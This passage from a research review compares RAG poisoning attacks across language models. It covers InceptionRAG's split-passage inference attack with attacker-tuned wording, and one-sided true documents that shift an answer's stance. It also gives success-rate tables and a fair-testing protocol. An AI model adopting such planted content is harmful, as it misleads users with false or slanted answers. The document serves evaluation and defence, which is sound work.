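*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which no single passage gives the planted answer. In its example, one passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and another says that the country that won those Games also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that combines the two will wrongly conclude that Argentina, rather than France, won the World Cup.

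Each prompt contained ten passages, two of them planted. The attackers could add wording tuned to the model under attack and revise it after seeing the replies, using up to 25 queries per question. The table gives success rates with and without that wording.

| Model | Untuned: Natural Questions | Untuned: HotpotQA | Untuned: MS-MARCO | Tuned: Natural Questions | Tuned: HotpotQA | Tuned: MS-MARCO |
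|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.7% | 51.3% | 33.3% | 80.3% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 49.0% | 61.3% | 28.0% | 83.6% | 87.6% | 81.6% |

The untuned results are better for comparing models, because the tuned tests gave each model different text and counted a success if any of several attempts worked. In the untuned tests, Gemini has the lowest rate on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA and Grok on MS-MARCO, so there is no consistent ranking. In the tuned tests, Gemini has the highest rate every time, but by no more than eight points, and with about 100 questions per dataset, a gap of that size could be chance.

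Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to this attack because they reason better. On Natural Questions, the tuned attack had a success rate of 88.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% against Llama-2-7B. The explanation is plausible, since a model that can't connect the two passages can't reach the false conclusion. But Google hasn't published Gemini's size, and the two models also differ in developer and age. A better test would compare several sizes from one series and check whether each model can draw the same kind of inference from true passages.

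Even so, the result suggests that a low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model can resist planted facts. Llama-2-7B was among the models most easily misled by PoisonedRAG, whose passages state the planted answer outright. It did much better against an attack that requires inference, perhaps only because it failed to make the inference.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary PoisonedRAG passages against Gemini 2.0 Flash, again with two planted passages among ten. The success rate was 32.3% on Natural Questions, 51.3% on MS-MARCO and 76.2% on HotpotQA. The 44-point difference between datasets for this one model is as large as many of the reported gaps between models.

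### True documents that support only one side

An attacker can also mislead without planting anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested planted documents that made accurate arguments for one side of a controversial issue. Language models wrote the 588 documents. Two people checked 252 of them and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

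The test had 210 questions on 42 topics. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer as supporting the position in question (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1), and the stance score is the average rating. Planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents that took a side on each topic. Every generator received the same questions, document collections and retrieval results. The table gives the scores with no defence, first with supporting documents planted and then with opposing ones. The Claude scores come from the study's main experiment and the rest from its comparison of generators.

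| Model | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

The last column is more useful for comparing models than either score alone. A model may favour one side before it reads anything, and the column shows the difference between two runs on the same questions, which largely removes that bias. By this measure, the planted documents shifted four of the five models by similar amounts and Gemma by about half as much.

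The Gemma result is less certain because Yang and colleagues left out refusals and replies blocked by content filters, and Gemma had the most of these. With supporting documents planted, 11 of its 210 replies were blocked and 7 were refusals. With opposing documents, 1 was blocked and 8 were refusals. Even if all 27 excluded replies had followed the planted documents, Gemma's difference would have been about 0.51, still the smallest in the table.

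Remembering the facts can't protect a model here, because the planted claims are true. Changing the mix of evidence helped more than a warning. When Claude Opus 4.8 was warned that the documents might be one-sided, its score fell only from +0.373 to +0.256 with supporting documents planted, and moved from −0.325 to −0.291 with opposing ones. Without the warning, choosing two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document where possible brought the scores to +0.153 and +0.038. With both the warning and the balanced selection, the four models in the generator comparison all scored between −0.034 and +0.063, so the differences between them nearly disappeared.

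This study measures the position an answer takes on a disputed question, so its scores can't be converted into adoption rates for false facts. The prompt also told the models not to refuse just because the evidence was limited, which would have hidden the sort of caution GPT-5-mini showed.

### Where the rankings agree

| Study | Task | Instruction or prompt | Measure | Least to most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
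| Cui and Liu | Factual questions, five attacks | Question with retrieved passages | Reply matches a planted answer | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5, then Llama 3 and both Gemma models |
| Jiao and colleagues | Factual questions, PoisonedRAG passages | Answer from the passages or reply "I don't know" | Reply contains the planted answer | GPT-4o, Llama-2-13B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Factual questions, answer must be inferred | Answer based on the context | Reply contains the planted answer or another wording of it | No consistent order without tuning |
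| Yang and colleagues | Controversial questions, true documents | Use only the documents, and don't refuse just because evidence is limited | Average stance, rated by a model | Gemma 4, Claude Opus 4.8, then Kimi, DeepSeek and Llama 4 |

No model appears in more than one of these rankings, so they can be compared only by developer. OpenAI's models gave the planted answer less often than Meta's in the studies by Cui and Liu and by Jiao and colleagues. InceptionRAG found the reverse, with the tuned attack succeeding far more often against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against Llama-2-7B. Pereira and colleagues also found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer more often than Llama 4 Scout. In PoisonedRAG's original tests, the results for GPT-4 and the Llama models were too close to rank.

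Results for Google's Gemma series are similarly inconsistent. The two older Gemma models adopted the most planted answers in Cui and Liu's tests, while Gemma 4 moved least in the stance test. The newer model may be more resistant, or the tasks may require different abilities.

The studies agree that models from the same developer can differ greatly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini were 49 points apart on Natural Questions, a larger gap than the 37 points between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 7B. Tests of harmful advice and planted instructions, such as *Semantic Chameleon* and INFUSE, also found large differences among OpenAI's models.

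### Adjusting for what each model knows

Two models can treat planted passages identically and still get different scores because one knows more. Suppose both adopt 30% of planted answers on facts they know and 90% on facts they don't. The first model knows 80 of the 100 facts in the test, and the second knows 40. If $k$ is the share of facts a model knows, its overall adoption rate is

$$a = k\,a_{\text{known}} + (1-k)\,a_{\text{unknown}}$$

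This gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% for the first model and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 90% = 66% for the second. The first model looks much more resistant, although the two behave alike when they have the same knowledge.

A difference in knowledge can even reverse the comparison. A third model might also know 80 of the facts but adopt 40% of planted answers on those and 95% on the rest. It would be easier to mislead than the second model on both known and unknown facts, yet its overall rate would be lower, at 51% compared with 66%.

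Testers can correct for this by calculating the two rates separately and combining them with the same weights for every model. If the tester gives known facts a weight of 60% and unknown facts 40%, the first two models both score 54%, and the third scores 62%. The weights affect the scores, so a report should also give the separate rates. An operator choosing a model for a particular collection may want the unadjusted rate as well, because a model that knows more about the subject will adopt fewer planted answers there.

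Another option is to compare the models only on questions that both answer correctly without retrieved text. This makes the questions identical but discards many of them. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 40, they share between 20 and 40. The shared questions will also tend to be about famous facts, which models recall best.

The same formula shows how much of a gap knowledge could explain. If two models have the same $a_{\text{known}}$ and $a_{\text{unknown}}$, their overall rates differ by $(a_{\text{unknown}}-a_{\text{known}})$ times the difference in the share of facts they know. With the invented rates of 30% and 90%, GPT-4o would have to know 67 more of every 100 answers than Llama-2-13B to produce the smallest gap in Jiao and colleagues' table. The largest gap, 64 points, would be impossible because these rates allow at most 60. Knowledge probably explains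 only part of GPT-4o's advantage, unless real adoption rates depend on it much more than the invented ones do. A closed-book run on the same 100 questions would give a firmer answer.

### Other reasons for a difference in scores

A prompt can favour one model over another, as Lai and Huang's results for o4-mini showed. Explicitly allowing the reply "I don't know" helps a model that tends to abstain, while an instruction to answer from the context removes much of that advantage.

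Model settings can affect the results and are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and allowed replies of up to 100 tokens, while Yang and colleagues used the default settings of the service that ran the models unless they specified otherwise. At a higher temperature, a model may give the planted answer in one run and the correct one in the next, so running each question only once adds noise. A limit on reply length has more effect on a model that writes out its reasoning than on one that answers immediately.

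A provider's content filter can distort a comparison even if the tester doesn't count blocked replies as failed attacks. Yang and colleagues excluded them, which means each model's score covers a slightly different set of questions. The filter may also be absent when another company hosts the same model.

Comparisons also depend on how the false passages were produced. Yigit-Sert had Llama-3.1-8B write them and then tested that model against GPT-4o. A model might be more easily misled by text in its own style, or its developer might have trained it on similar text. Tuning passages against one model and then testing several tends to make that model look the most vulnerable. Tuning separately against each model, as in InceptionRAG, instead measures how well an attacker can do with a given number of attempts.

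A model's name may not identify exactly which model was tested. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and companies that host open-weight models may compress them to different degrees. Two studies of "Llama 3" can also involve different sizes, or a base model in one and a chat model in the other.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following steps deal with most of these problems:

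1. Fix the questions, planted answers and passages before testing any model. People, or a model outside the comparison, should write the passages, and every generator should receive the same text.
2. Ask each model every question closed-book several times, and sort the questions into those it knows, those it doesn't know and those it answers inconsistently.
3. Put the passages into the prompt directly, without a retriever, so that every model sees every planted passage. Rotate the order of the passages.
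4. Run each question with clean passages, with the planted passage alone, and with the planted passage beside a true one. On questions the model gets wrong closed-book, also supply a true passage alone.
5. Repeat the test with at least two prompts, one that allows "I don't know" and one that asks for the best available answer.
6. Match the temperature, the limit on reply length and, where possible, the amount of reasoning. Record the exact version, the provider and the date, and test all the models over the same few days.
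7. Code each reply by its outcome, not just as a success or failure, and count blocked and empty replies separately from abstentions.
8. Use a judge that is not one of the models under test, and have people check a sample of replies from each model, because the judge may make more mistakes with one model's style than with another's.
9. Report adoption separately for known and unknown facts, then the adjusted rate, with the rates of abstention and of accepting true passages beside it.

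This comparison needs more questions than most studies have used. Suppose two models' true rates of adopting planted answers on facts they know are 30% and 40%. Detecting that gap four times out of five takes about 355 known facts per model if the models answer different questions. If they answer the same questions and their outcomes differ on a quarter of them, about 195 are enough, and the right test is McNemar's.

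A claim about families needs several models from each, because the models in a family also differ from one another. If the adoption rates within each family have a standard deviation of $s$ and the tester includes $m$ models from each of two families, the standard error of the difference between the family averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

In INFUSE, the five GPT models' rates had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation and four models per family, the standard error of the difference between family averages is about 7 points, so a gap of up to 17 points could be chance. Testing each model on more questions would barely reduce that uncertainty, because it comes from having so few models.
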